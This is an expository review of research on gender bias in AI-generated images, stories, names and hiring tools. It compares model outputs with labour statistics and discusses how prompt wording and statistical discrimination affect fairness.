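Women make up about one in thirty of the engineers in these pictures but about one in six real engineers, so the pictures clearly amplify the real imbalance. But the generators drew too many men in almost every job, including those that people think of as women's work. If they had only exaggerated job stereotypes, nearly all the hair stylists would have been women. Across the 20 occupations in the study, women's real share averages about 50%, but only 24% of the pictures showed women. The generators seem to draw men by default, much like the masculine default in Spanish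 translations, although grammar can't be the cause here because the prompts were in English.

The newest version in the study, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, came closest to the real figures, with an average shortfall of 20 percentage points. The shortfall was 27 points in the oldest version and 31 in the version just before the newest, so progress had not been steady. The newest version also drew 98% of pilots as men, compared with 80–88% in the earlier versions and 91% in reality. Gupta and Brown had one reviewer check the classifying program on only 50 pictures, and the reviewer agreed with it on 48. Errors at that rate couldn't produce gaps this large, but could affect comparisons between versions only a few points apart.

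The big commercial generators are less skewed. In *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, OpenAI's GPT Image 1 and Google's Imagen 4 each drew a man for 24 of 25 stereotypically male professions. Across all the systems tested, the share of men in pictures of these professions was about 8.5 percentage points higher than in global labour data. For stereotypically female professions, the share did not differ detectably from the labour data. Kay and colleagues had found the same asymmetry in search results from 2013.

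A skew is avoidable, however. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) compared two image generators with Finnish job statistics. In occupations where more than 90% of workers are women, 98% of Ideogram's pictures showed women. The share was 48% in balanced occupations and 8% in occupations with fewer than 10% women. For OpenAI's DALL·E 3, the figures were 47%, 3% and 2%. Ideogram's pictures match the real proportions about as closely as supporters of the factual view could hope, but the match doesn't show how it came about. Ideogram's training pictures may have been representative, or its developers may have adjusted the results until they looked right, which would be a value choice that happened to favour accuracy.

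Results for a single product may not generalise either. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) used 50 pictures for each of 30 professions and compared the results with an equal split of men and women. It found no consistent direction of skew in the four systems. In some professions, more than half of the people DALL·E drew were women, although in the Finnish comparison it had drawn hardly any women outside the jobs with the highest shares of women.

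Pictures can also misrepresent the ages of the women they do show. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) examines age because it is a matter of fact. American census data show no systematic age difference between working men and women, but in nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia and other sites, the women were consistently younger than the men. In production and service industries, women were older than men in every census year examined, but in Google's pictures the men were older. The census doesn't give ages by gender for single occupations, so these comparisons use whole industries.

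Part of the evidence comes from celebrities, whose real ages are public. On the film site IMDb, the women were on average 6.5 years younger than the men when photographed. Those pictures are accurate about the people in them. A person or program would be misled only by treating film stars as a sample of working people, which is the kind of mistake Munton warned about.

Language models reproduce the pattern too. Guilbeault and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write 34,560 CVs for 54 occupations, using male and female names matched for popularity and the age they suggest. For the same occupation, the women it invented were 1.6 years younger than the men and had 0.9 years less experience. This is hard to defend as a use of base rates, because the workforce has no such age gap.

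### Stories and characters

When recent language models write stories about people at work, they mostly err in the opposite direction from image generators. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked ten models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to begin a story about a character in a given job and give the character's full name. They did this 75 times for each of 106 occupations and inferred the characters' gender from their names, which was correct for nearly 99% of the stories they checked by hand.

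All ten models produced too many women. Depending on the model, the average share of men was 14 to 29 percentage points below the American workforce figure. Women made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, while men did in only five. Some occupations that are balanced or slightly male in reality, such as lawyer, were mostly female in the outputs.

But the order of the jobs, from most female to most male, stayed much the same. Chen and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau. To calculate it, take every possible pair of jobs and check whether two lists rank the pair in the same order:

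tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

A tau of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The stories from Gemma 2 27B, a Google model, had a tau of 0.62 with the labour statistics and 0.72 with people's ratings of how male or female each job seems. If there are no ties, the stories put 81% of job pairs in the same order as the statistics and 86% in the same order as the ratings. For all ten models, tau was higher with the ratings than with the statistics, by between 0.03 and 0.12.

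The share of women can rise in every job without changing how the jobs rank by that share. For example, if the odds of a female character were four times as high in every job, engineers would go from 16% to 43% women and teachers from 74% to 92%, but the ranking would stay the same.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the models reflect stereotypes more than the workforce. *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2023), an earlier study of how models interpret pronouns, and Garg and colleagues' analysis of word embeddings reached the same conclusion. I find the agreement between the three more persuasive than the tau figures alone. For GPT-4o the difference was tiny (0.57 against 0.54), and the comparison slightly favours the ratings, because the labour statistics combine jobs such as "writer" and "author" that the ratings keep separate. Stereotypes and real shares also overlap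 a good deal, as they did with the embeddings.

Chen and colleagues suspect that post-training added the extra women. In stories from GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released before such training became common, 82% of the main characters were men. But GPT-2 XL is older and much smaller than the other models, and its developers trained it on different text, so the difference may have other causes. The OLMo 3 experiment, which followed one model through its training, is better evidence that post-training adds women, although the base model already tended to show too many women.

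Either way, a shift this large is hard to explain on the factual view. American employment did not change from mostly male to mostly female between GPT-2 and GPT-4o, so the share of women in a model's stories can't simply reflect employment. The ranking of jobs is more likely to reflect facts, although they may be facts about people's opinions. The value view explains the change in share more easily, but nobody has shown that developers wanted this result. It could be a side effect of rewarding something else, such as a particular style of storytelling.

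Even text models don't overrepresent women in every occupation. *Generating the Modal Worker* compared the workers that models invented for 41 occupations with American data and found that women were only modestly overrepresented on average. They were overrepresented in professional jobs and in traditionally female ones such as nursing, while men were overrepresented among truck drivers, construction workers and electricians. In those manual jobs, the models amplified the existing imbalance, as the image generators did.

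Stories with no job in the prompt can lean towards men. Masoudian, Escobedo and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes*, asked five models for stories that a child could understand and counted the gendered words and names. About 72% of these were male in GPT-4o's stories, although Chen and colleagues had found that the same model mostly wrote about women when it had to name a worker. Masoudian and colleagues counted every gendered word while Chen and colleagues counted only the main character, but GPT-4o clearly shouldn't be described as leaning towards one gender in general. Four of the five models leaned towards men to a similar degree, and the smallest model was close to balanced. Masoudian and colleagues treat an even split as ideal, and there are no real proportions for characters in children's stories that they could have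 used instead.

*Once Upon a Bias* (Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues, 2026) looked at what happens in such stories instead of who appears in them. The researchers asked 16 models for bedtime stories of 100 to 200 words, and changed only whether the listener was a daughter or a son. The requests covered 35 countries and 12 kinds of storyteller, from mothers to older brothers, and produced 62,873 usable stories. The researchers counted words from published lists, such as words for agency (acting and achieving) and communion (caring and belonging).

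Stories for sons used agency words 8.5% more often and communion words 6.7% less often. They used words for assertiveness 18.9% more often and words for sociability 14.4% less often. All 15 models with enough usable stories shifted the balance towards agency for sons, although in one the shift was too small to be sure of.

These differences are slight in a single story. Agency words rose from 32.1 to 34.9 per thousand, or about one extra word in every two or three stories of 150 words. A parent wouldn't notice that, but the extra words would add up for a child who heard such stories every night. The counts include words about every character, so they don't show that the heroes of the sons' stories were bolder. Three people who compared 50 pairs of stories agreed fairly consistently, but their impressions didn't always match the word counts.

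It's hard to say what an accurate result would be here. Muthukumarana and colleagues use a standard of equal treatment, under which a child's gender shouldn't systematically limit what the stories offer if the parent says nothing about the child's interests. Someone could object that sons and daughters differ on average in the stories they enjoy, and that a model may reasonably guess on that basis. The study doesn't test this factual claim, and its word lists measure how closely the stories fit stereotypes rather than what children like.

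### Named people

Questions about real people are easier to mark, because a chatbot that names the wrong Nobel Prize winner is mistaken whatever anyone thinks about gender. Rhue, Goethals and Sundararajan (2024), in *Evaluating LLMs for Gender Disparities in Notable Persons*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to name Nobel laureates, best actor and best actress Oscar winners, and founders of small companies. They asked each question repeatedly and recorded whether the model gave the right name, invented a wrong one or declined to answer.

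GPT-3.5's results differed for men and women on these measures. GPT-4 was more accurate and the gaps shrank, but some remained, notably in how often it declined to answer. When GPT-3.5 invented a name, the name was more likely to be female if the words in the question were more strongly associated with women. This link disappeared with GPT-4, which suggests that gender associations matter most when a model lacks the relevant fact, and that better knowledge can displace them.

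Rhue and colleagues also describe possible reasons for the gender balance in the names a model gives. If 60% of the people in a field are men, a model might name men at about that rate because it has learned the real distribution. It might name men more than 90% of the time because of stereotyped associations. Or its developers might have imposed some other proportion. The factual view predicts the first of these.

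In a later study, *Who Gets Recommended?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude and GLM, a Chinese model, for 50 important scholars in each of four fields of AI research, such as machine learning. They compared the answers with lists of leading scholars they had compiled from citation counts and their own screening, and found no evidence that the models recommended too many men. This is probably the most relevant result in the literature for someone who asks a chatbot to name the best engineers, since it concerns real names in a technical field.

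This evidence is weaker than it sounds, however. The models were bad at the task in general. Only 15% of GPT-4o's recommendations and 20% of Claude's were correct, and GLM did so badly that the researchers left it out of most of the analysis. Lists of 50 names are also too short to reveal moderate differences. If the real list had ten women and the model's had five, the share of women would be halved, but the difference would not be statistically significant on a standard test (p is about 0.16).

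The choice of comparator matters here too, because citation counts measure reputation, and Tian and colleagues cite research showing that women's work receives less recognition than it should.

### Do skewed outputs change what people think?

A mismatch with reality matters more if the gender of people in pictures influences viewers. Several experiments have tested for this influence, all using image search results rather than generated pictures. They found an effect, but its size varied greatly.

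For familiar jobs, image search results with a skewed gender balance change people's estimates of the share of women only slightly. Kay and colleagues asked people what percentage of workers in various occupations were women, and the estimates were quite accurate. Two weeks later they showed the same people image search results with an altered gender balance and asked again. On average, the pictures accounted for about 7% of the new estimates, and people's earlier opinions accounted for most of the rest. Someone who had said 30% and then saw results in which 80% of the people pictured were women would have moved to roughly 33 or 34%.

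Guilbeault and colleagues' 2024 experiment, with 423 Americans, found a similarly small effect. Some participants searched Google Images for pictures of occupations and others searched Google News for descriptions. A control group looked up unrelated things, such as apples and guitars. Everyone then rated how strongly they linked each occupation with men or women, on the same scale from −1 to 1. Ratings from the group that searched for pictures were 0.06 further from neutral than those from either of the other groups, which is 3% of the length of the scale. Text had no detectable effect. The difference was much larger for a few occupations. For example, the average rating for "model" was −0.32 after text and −0.62 after pictures.

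The image group also linked men with science and women with the arts more strongly than the control group did on an Implicit Association Test, even three days later. It did not clearly differ from the text group. Psychologists dispute how reliable the test is, and Guilbeault and colleagues call their results on it only suggestive.

The effects were much larger when people had no earlier opinion about a job. Vlasceanu and Amodio showed 130 Americans pictures of four jobs that few of them knew, such as "peruker" (a wig-maker). For some jobs 90% of the people in the pictures were men, and for others half were. The researchers then asked whether a man or a woman was more likely to do each job. People answered "a woman" 58% of the time after the balanced pictures and 31% of the time after the mostly male ones. When they had to choose between a male and a female applicant, they picked the woman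 roughly 64% of the time after the balanced pictures and 39% after the mostly male ones.

The difference in hiring choices was large, about 25 percentage points, and two further studies of similar size gave results in the same direction. But the participants were filling imaginary vacancies, immediately after seeing the pictures, with almost no other information. The effect would probably be smaller for an employer who reads applications and knows the trade. The result may be a better guide to how children learn about jobs than to how engineering firms hire.

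The 2025 experiment on age had similar results. After finding and uploading a picture of a woman in some occupation, people estimated its workers' age as 1.75 years lower than the control group did. After uploading a picture of a man, they estimated it as 0.64 years higher than the control group did. The researchers randomly assigned who searched for occupations, but participants picked the pictures themselves. Someone who already thought of an occupation as young and female may have been more likely to pick a picture of a young woman.

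Rohrbach and colleagues tested how search results affect people's beliefs about a fact that can be checked. They showed 607 people in the United States and Britain a mock page of search results for their own lower house of parliament, with either equal numbers of men and women or nine men to one woman. They then asked what share of the house's members were women. After the mostly male page, the average estimate was 10.9 percentage points too low. An experiment with 781 other Americans found a similar effect. The researchers acknowledge that the nine-to-one page was much more skewed than most of the real search results. The indirect effect on how electable people thought women were was also small, at 0.17 points on a scale from −5 to 5.

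The people who saw equal numbers of men and women were almost exactly right on average, although the page greatly overstated the share of women in both parliaments. They evidently did not assume that the pictures showed the real proportions. An output that departs from those proportions therefore doesn't necessarily mislead people, and may even give them more accurate beliefs than one that matches.

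## How much does the wording of a request change the answer?

GPT-4o's stories leaned towards women in one of the studies above and towards men in another, but those studies differed in more than the request. To measure the effect of wording, researchers have to keep the model and the job the same and change only the request.

### Asking about a job and writing about it

Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026) examined this in *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male When Generating*, a World Bank study of eight models. They began with a survey, because few figures exist outside the West on who does which job. They recruited 260 adults in Kenya, 205 in India, 200 in Nigeria and 30 in the United States through Facebook advertisements. Respondents rated who did each of 22 roles in their country, from −2 (almost always men) to +2 (almost always women). Twelve of the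 roles were occupations, such as engineer, cook and secretary, and ten were household activities, such as shopping for groceries.

The researchers then made two kinds of request to each model. In the direct version, they asked who typically did the job in a given country and told the model to give its best estimate instead of answering "it depends". In the media version, they asked for video scripts, films, podcasts and images without mentioning gender. A typical request was for a short video script "featuring an American person working as a medical doctor". A program scored each result as −2 if the main character was a man, +2 if she was a woman, and 0 if the gender was unclear or there was no single main character.

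When asked directly, the eight models' answers largely agreed with the survey. The average correlation was 0.81 for the five general-purpose models, which included GPT-5.1. The other three were adapted to Indian, Kenyan or Nigerian languages. When the eight models wrote media, their scores moved 0.72 points towards men on average. For the general-purpose models, the male share rose from roughly 44% in their answers to roughly 66% in their media. Studies of film and television have found a male share of about 75%.

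The average hides large differences between roles:

| Role | Score when asked who does it | Score of main characters in media |
|---|---|---|
| Cook | +1.16 | −0.94 |
| Grocery shopping | +1.57 | −0.01 |
| Primary school teacher | +1.73 | +0.49 |
| Secretary | +0.94 | +0.51 |
| Medical doctor | −0.81 | −0.33 |
| Engineer | −1.27 | −1.05 |
| Legislator | −1.44 | −0.66 |

For engineers, the wording made little difference. Most were men, both in the models' direct answers and in what the models wrote about them. Most of the cooks the models wrote about were also men, even though their direct answers had most cooks as women. This looks more like the male default that Gupta and Brown found in image generators than an exaggeration of the models' own answers, which would have made nearly all the cooks women.

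The ambiguity of the word "cook" may explain part of the change for cooks. A model asked who cooks in Kenya may answer about family meals, while a script about somebody's occupation calls for a professional cook. The Yoruba translation also confused "cook" with "police officer". Grocery shopping is less ambiguous, but it still moved 1.58 points towards men.

Seven roles moved towards women, including doctor and legislator. Kazemi and colleagues explain that these roles already leaned male and had little room to become more so. That doesn't seem quite right for doctors, who started at −0.81 on a scale that goes down to −2. The media seem to have added men overall and narrowed the differences between roles.

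The size of the average shift depends on the scoring. A direct answer of "most often men" counts as −1, but a male character always counts as −2. When Kazemi and colleagues rescored the direct answers so that any lean counted as 2, the shift fell from 0.72 to 0.54 and was only borderline significant on their strictest test (p = 0.053). Scoring the direct answers with other programs gave shifts between 0.42 and 0.58. All of these shifts are towards men, but 0.72 is at the high end.

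The survey also measures what people believe, and its respondents were probably younger, more urban and better educated than their compatriots. The 30 Americans' answers still correlated at 0.95 with official employment figures for the twelve occupations. In India the correlation was only 0.42, although it was 0.89 for five formal occupations such as doctor and engineer. Official surveys undercount women's informal work, so it's hard to say whether the respondents' answers or the official figures are more accurate for Indian farmers or waiters.

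When asked for the facts, the same models gave answers that differed from their stories and were closer to what people in those countries said. This suggests that a model's stories may not show what it has learned about the world.

### The language of the request

Kazemi and colleagues made their requests about India, Kenya and Nigeria in both English and local languages. The male shares below are averages over all 22 roles. The figures for direct answers are approximate because they come from converting phrases such as "most often men" into percentages.

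| Country and language | Male share when asked | Male share in media |
|---|---|---|
| India, Hindi | 51% | 84% |
| India, English | 47% | 51% |
| Nigeria, Yoruba | 39% | 72% |
| Nigeria, Hausa | 41% | 50% |
| Nigeria, English | 43% | 51% |
| Kenya, Swahili | 47% | 62% |
| Kenya, English | 45% | 51% |
| United States, English | 41% | 51% |

English prompts produced only small shifts for the three countries outside the United States, none of them statistically significant. In Hindi, the share of men rose by 34 percentage points. The overall share of men was the same whichever country an English prompt named, so mentioning India in English is a poor substitute for writing the prompt in Hindi.

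Grammar doesn't explain the pattern. Hindi and Hausa both have masculine and feminine forms, but only Hindi had a clear shift. Yoruba and Swahili have no separate words for "he" and "she", and both shifted.

Kazemi and colleagues suspect that the training text causes the shift. Film scripts and subtitles make up much of the Yoruba narrative text on the web, and in one analysis of 232 Nigerian films, only 18% of the female characters had paid work. Hindi models draw heavily on Bollywood subtitles. Their explanation is plausible, but nobody has traced the shift to particular texts. The best clue comes from UlizaLlama3, a Swahili model whose developers trained it further on conversations that mostly involved pregnant women and new mothers. It was the only model whose media leaned more towards women than its direct answers did, and the difference was slight.

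The measurements in Yoruba and Swahili are also less reliable than the one in Hindi. Two people checked the program that identified the characters' gender, and its answers matched theirs in 69 of the 71 cases where both had named a gender. But they read English translations, which can add a "he" that the original lacks, as in the Turkish example, and this check wouldn't have caught that. Hindi verbs often show a person's gender, so translating them involves less guessing.

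In *Probing Gender Bias in Multilingual LLMs*, Kalhor and Bahrak (2025) compared English with Persian, which has no gendered pronouns. They described an imaginary person by profession, academic field, favourite colour or sport, and asked four models to suggest a suitable name, 100 times for each prompt. The engineers' names were almost all male in both languages. For academic fields, the names were more often male in Persian than in English, and Gemini 2.0 Flash suggested no women at all for engineering and technology. Kalhor and Bahrak cite a figure of about 70% for women's share of engineering and science graduates in Iran. Gemini's zero is clearly too low, even if the 70% figure is too high or is a poor guide to who works as an engineer.

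One study that compared Persian and English prompts concludes that gender disparities are greater in Persian, but its summary index was higher in English for three of the four models. The index measures the distance from an even split in either direction, so a field with 90% female names scores the same as one with 10%. English prompts produced more female names, which can make a field less balanced if women are already in the majority. Which language is "more biased" therefore depends on whether the standard is an even split or no lean towards men.

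### Telling the model to be fair or accurate

A user who dislikes the result can add an instruction to the request. Kazemi and colleagues repeated their media requests with three different instructions. In one, they asked for "diverse and balanced representation across genders". In another, they wrote "do not default to a male protagonist". In the third, they told the model to match the actual demographics of the people who did the job in that country.

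The two instructions about fairness produced too many women in seven of the eight models. They also disrupted the ranking of the roles. The correlation between GPT-5.1's media and the survey fell from 0.45 without any instruction to −0.09 with the instruction not to default to a man and −0.22 with the request for balance. In the last case, roles that people associated with men tended, if anything, to have more female characters than roles they associated with women.

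The instruction about demographics avoided the overshoot but did not reliably improve the results of any model. This is surprising, because the models had described those demographics fairly well when asked. One likely reason is that each request produced a single script, and the model had no record of its other scripts to help it balance the overall proportions. A user could avoid this problem by asking for a large cast at once, or by drawing each character's gender at random from the official figures and stating it in the request.

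Kazemi and colleagues didn't test an irrelevant instruction for comparison, so some of the changes may come from adding a sentence, whatever it says. They also point out that whether to aim for the survey's proportions or an even split is a value judgement that better instructions wouldn't settle.

### Can a model be both accurate and even-handed?

The limit that Huang and colleagues proved applies only to one set of answers at a time, so it doesn't show that accuracy and evenness conflict in general or that every instruction has to give up one of them.

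With two options, a model that is right 90% of the time can score at most 0.47 out of 1 for evenness, because 90 of every 100 answers name the same gender. With four options, the maximum is about 0.31, which the model reaches only if it spreads its wrong answers equally over the other three options. When a question has one right answer, being right means repeating that answer, so a low evenness score is not a defect.

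The researchers' test, FACT-OR-FAIR, shows that a model can be accurate on some questions and even-handed on others. For the objective questions, the researchers define a statistic, such as the unemployment rate, and ask which group has the highest or lowest. For the subjective questions, they turn the same statistic into an everyday scene. In one, a teacher judges which of four pupils is most likely to get good enough marks for university, given only their names, ages, genders and races. The researchers asked each subjective question 100 times, varying the four people at random.

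They also tried adding a sentence or two before the scene. The results for gender from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, were as follows:

| Request | Answers that matched the statistic | Evenness (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question about the statistic | 95.6% | 3 |
| Everyday scene | 54.4% | 97 |
| Scene after a news story about one person | 54.8% | 98 |
| Scene after a statement of the real statistic | 63.9% | 84 |

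A news story made hardly any difference to GPT-4o's choices, but stating the statistic made the model more likely to choose in line with it. Huang and colleagues classify this shift as a cognitive error. It could also be reasonable, since a user who supplies a statistic presumably wants the model to use it.

All six language models answered at least 84% of the direct questions about gender correctly. Four image generators scored between 49% and 58%, where guessing would give 50%. Their task was to draw a person "representing" the highest or lowest value of a statistic, which is much stranger than answering a direct question, so their low scores don't show that they contain less information about employment.

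The conflict returns when a single request has to serve both aims, as with pictures of engineers. An all-male set scores 0 for evenness, a set that matches the British engineering workforce scores 0.66, and only an even split scores 1. The proof doesn't establish which set developers should choose.

The limit also applies only to the evenness score. Huang and colleagues combine that score with a second measure, which compares a model's answers to "highest" and "lowest" questions. A model that answers "men" to both gets the top score on the second measure, and therefore a perfect combined fairness score, even though its answers are as uneven as possible.

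### Associations that direct questions miss

Many models reject stereotypes when a user states them openly. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 overwhelmingly disagreed with claims such as "women are bad at managing people". On a standard test with questions that couldn't be answered from the information given, it chose "not enough info" 98% of the time.

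They then gave eight models what looks like a word game. The model receives a shuffled list of words and two labels, such as "boy" and "girl", and has to write one label after each word. In one example, GPT-4 labelled five of seven science subjects "boy", including engineering, and five of seven arts and humanities subjects "girl". The score is the share of science words labelled "boy", plus the share of humanities words labelled "girl", minus 1:

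5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43

A score of 1 means a perfect match with the stereotype, and 0 means no overall lean. All eight models linked science with boys.

Bai and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to write short profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then suggest which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. It tended to give Ben the management workshop. Yes-or-no questions about one person at a time showed much less of this bias. For example, GPT-4 agreed 91% of the time that female students should study science, and 100% of the time that they should study humanities.

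With race, gender, religion and health combined, a one-point rise in the association score multiplied the odds of a stereotyped decision by about 2.7. But in this analysis, GPT-4 did the word-association task and made the decision in the same prompt. A model that has just paired Julia with "wedding" may give her the wedding workshop partly because that choice is consistent with the pairing.

Bai and colleagues call the associations implicit bias, psychologists' term for people's automatic associations. The comparison is loose, as they recognise. The human test measures reaction times, while the model writes out its associations, and the researchers make no claim about whether those associations are conscious. *Could you be wrong* (2025) points out that the label "implicit" is used partly because the model only has to produce the word pairs.

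The model also has to match "engineering" with one of the two labels, and the obvious way to complete the task is to use the stereotype. A person who thought that women made excellent engineers might guess what the exercise was about and fill in the list the same way. A high score shows that the model has learned the stereotype and will use it when nothing else guides the choice, but not that the model has a different opinion from the one in its polite answers. Bai and colleagues don't want the association to disappear entirely, because a model without it might be unable to recognise a stereotype.

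Psychologists also disagree about what implicit bias in people reflects. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) explains that many once saw implicit associations as attitudes people were unwilling or unable to admit. A newer view is that people absorb these associations from what regularly occurs together around them, regardless of what they believe. That account fits language models well, since they also learn from what occurs together.

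Apsel and Jones repeated the word game on fifteen stereotypes with newer models, with and without letting them reason before answering. Claude Opus 4.1's average score fell from 0.59 to 0.18 when it could reason first. The average for OpenAI's models fell from 0.41 to 0.13, but this compared two different models, GPT-4.1 and o3. Reasoning made almost no difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash or Llama 3.3. Among the stereotypes that reasoning reduced most was the pairing of men's names with careers and women's with family.

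Apsel and Jones also tested words unrelated to social groups. "Cause" is neutral in itself but usually appears near bad things, as in "cause damage", while "restore" usually appears near good ones. The models tended to pair such words accordingly, and reasoning didn't weaken this tendency. So reasoning doesn't seem to suppress learned associations in general. Apsel and Jones suggest that it may let some models apply values from their post-training, which would cover gender but not the word "cause". If they are right, models learn gender associations from text and developers train them to hold those associations back, and the wording and settings of a request determine whether the associations appear in the answer.

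Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, offer a different explanation for the gap between direct and indirect tests. They argue that post-training makes models less aware of race, and that this increases stereotyped word associations. In the word game, "black" could mean just the colour, so safeguards against racism may not be triggered. This explanation would be harder to apply to gender, because "boy" and "girl" are much less ambiguous.

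*A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on links between gender and careers or science, and found strong associations in some models and few or none in others. It also warns that counting refusals and malformed answers as if they went against the stereotype distorts the scores.

Indirect tests can still be useful if they predict what models do in ordinary use. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) describes an adapted association test whose scores correlated above 0.85 with the sentiment of text that models later wrote, but that test concerned neutral words, not gender. Kazemi and colleagues cite a study by Lum and colleagues that found no correlation, in English, between artificial bias tests and realistic tasks. The safest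 way to learn how a model writes film scripts is to test it on that task.

### The user's own phrasing

In all these experiments, the researchers changed what they asked for. People can also ask for the same thing in different styles, and women and men write somewhat differently on average. *It's How You Ask* (Van Koevering and Field, 2026) tested whether these differences affect the help they get with professional writing.

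Researchers took 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters, and had GPT-4 rewrite each one in two styles. One version had more features linguists associate with women, such as hedges ("maybe", "I think"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), "we" instead of "I", and adjectives like "lovely". The other removed these features and was more direct. People who compared 60 of the rewritten requests with the originals judged that 57 still asked for the same thing.

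Four models, all fairly old or small, wrote more formal documents when the request was in the direct style. For emails and job applications, they usually also used longer words and wrote text that was harder to read. Van Koevering and Field also describe the responses to the other style as shorter, but word count differed clearly only in GPT-4's emails. The style of the request made no detectable difference to how polite or confident the documents were.

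It's less clear that the effect of phrasing has anything to do with gender. When the researchers told the model to sign the document with a typical man's or woman's name, the name had virtually no effect. They suggest that models may treat phrasing as a sign of the user's gender, partly because one small Llama model represented both the phrasing and the gender of the name most clearly at the same stage of its processing. But they also found that the two representations were largely independent, which counts against that idea.

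A simpler explanation is that people who write casually get casual replies. Van Koevering and Field tried to rule this out by checking whether, for example, the readability of a request predicted the readability of the response. Such measures of the request explained at most 34% of the variation in the responses. The models could still be responding to the overall tone, or to what the words literally ask. In one example, the user writes "Let's compose an email together", and the model begins by saying it is happy to help and suggesting a structure. This makes the response chattier, but it is also what the user asked for.

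The practical effect is probably smaller than in the experiment, which put several features into each request. In a large collection of real requests, only about 5% of full sentences contained a hedge, and fewer than 1% contained a tag question. An email that is easier to read also isn't necessarily worse. A plainer job application might hurt or help someone's chances of getting an interview, and the study didn't show the documents to employers.

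If the difference turns out to matter, it would affect anyone who writes in that style, including men. It would still affect women more, even though the user never states a gender and the model may not represent one. Removing names and pronouns from requests wouldn't prevent this.

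## Do facts about groups justify different treatment of individuals?

Amazon spent several years building a program that gave job applicants between one and five stars, then abandoned it because it favoured men. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report, is based on the accounts of five people familiar with the work. The team started in 2014, and by 2015 Amazon had realised that the program didn't treat men and women alike when scoring them for software and other technical jobs.

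Amazon's recruiting program had learned from ten years of CVs sent to the company, mostly by men, according to Recruiter's *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018). It marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". It also marked down graduates of certain women's colleges, and Goodman points out in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women* that presumably few of Amazon's engineers had attended them. Dastin adds that it favoured verbs more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon made the program ignore the terms the company had found, but couldn't be sure the program wouldn't pick up others.

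Nobody outside Amazon knows how large the penalty was, or whether it kept anyone from being hired. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, while Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at its recommendations but didn't rely on them alone. Amazon also hasn't said what it trained the program to predict, which makes a big difference.

A shortage of women among past applicants doesn't necessarily produce the penalty. Suppose 900 men and 100 women had applied, and Amazon had hired 10% of each. A program that predicts who gets hired would have no basis for marking down "women's", because women succeeded as often as men. If Amazon had hired 11% of the men and 1% of the women, the program would learn the penalty, but it would be copying recruiters' decisions, which may or may not have been fair. A program that rewards resemblance to the people already hired could penalise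 the word in both cases, because at least 90 of the 100 people hired would be men. Goodman argues that this last kind of program is virtually guaranteed to reproduce the existing workforce.

The tool was inaccurate as well as unfair. According to Arab News (2018), which carried the report, the technology was returning results "almost at random" when Amazon shut the project down.

### The case for using group averages

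A program that predicted well would raise a harder question. Economists use the term statistical discrimination for judging a person partly by the average of a group the person belongs to. In the simplest version, the employer combines the two pieces of information like this:

estimate = w × the applicant's own score + (1 − w) × the group's average

Suppose that a man and a woman both score 80 on their CVs, that men average 70 and women 66, and that w is 0.6. These figures are invented. The estimates are:

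- for the man, (0.6 × 80) + (0.4 × 70) = 76
- for the woman, (0.6 × 80) + (0.4 × 66) = 74.4

If the company interviews everyone with an estimate of at least 75, it will interview him but not her. She needed a score of 81 to reach that estimate, and he needed 78.4.

People who defend this practice say that it gives the best available estimate, and under certain assumptions they are right. A CV score is an imperfect measure. Someone who scores well above average probably has more ability than most, but has probably also been a little lucky, so the best guess about their ability lies somewhere between their score and the average. The weight depends on how reliable the score is:

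w = variance of ability within the group ÷ (variance of ability within the group + variance of measurement error)

If ability has a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 60 and the error has a variance of 40, w is 60 ÷ (60 + 40) = 0.6. If ability and error follow bell curves, the averages are correct and the score is equally reliable for men and women, no other formula has a smaller average squared error. An employer can use this formula without disliking women or holding any false belief about them.

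The same assumptions also show how little the group average contributes. If men and women apply in equal numbers, the typical errors are as follows:

| What the employer uses | Typical error, in points |
|---|---|
| One score, ignoring gender | 4.96 |
| One score and the average for each gender | 4.90 |
| Two independent scores, ignoring gender | 3.90 |
| Two independent scores and the average for each gender | 3.87 |

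Using gender improves the estimate by 0.06 points, while a second test of the same quality improves it by more than a full point. The harm to the woman is much more noticeable, because the company will always rank her below a man with the same score, even though there is a 41% chance that she is better.

### Objections and replies

The formula requires the correct averages, which the employer may not have. The relevant average is for women who apply for this job, and it may be quite different from the average for women in general, or even for women in the profession. If women who doubt their chances don't apply, those who do may average 70, like the men. The program would then underestimate each of them by 1.6 points with no gain in accuracy.

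Language models have made mistakes of this kind, such as the age and experience gap in the CVs that GPT-4o mini generated. In an article for the University of California, Walsh reports that ChatGPT also rated older male applicants as more qualified.

Employers can't easily get better figures, because they only learn how well people do the job by hiring them. A company that turns down nearly all women will have very little evidence that it was wrong to. Programs can also create the problem themselves. Sky TG24's *Quando l'AI discrimina nei colloqui di lavoro* (2026) describes a hiring simulation run by researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago. The ethnic groups in it were invented, so the language models could not have been repeating old prejudice about them from their training text. The models still formed new stereotypes from their experience in the simulation and sorted the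 groups into different kinds of job, with worse results than human participants.

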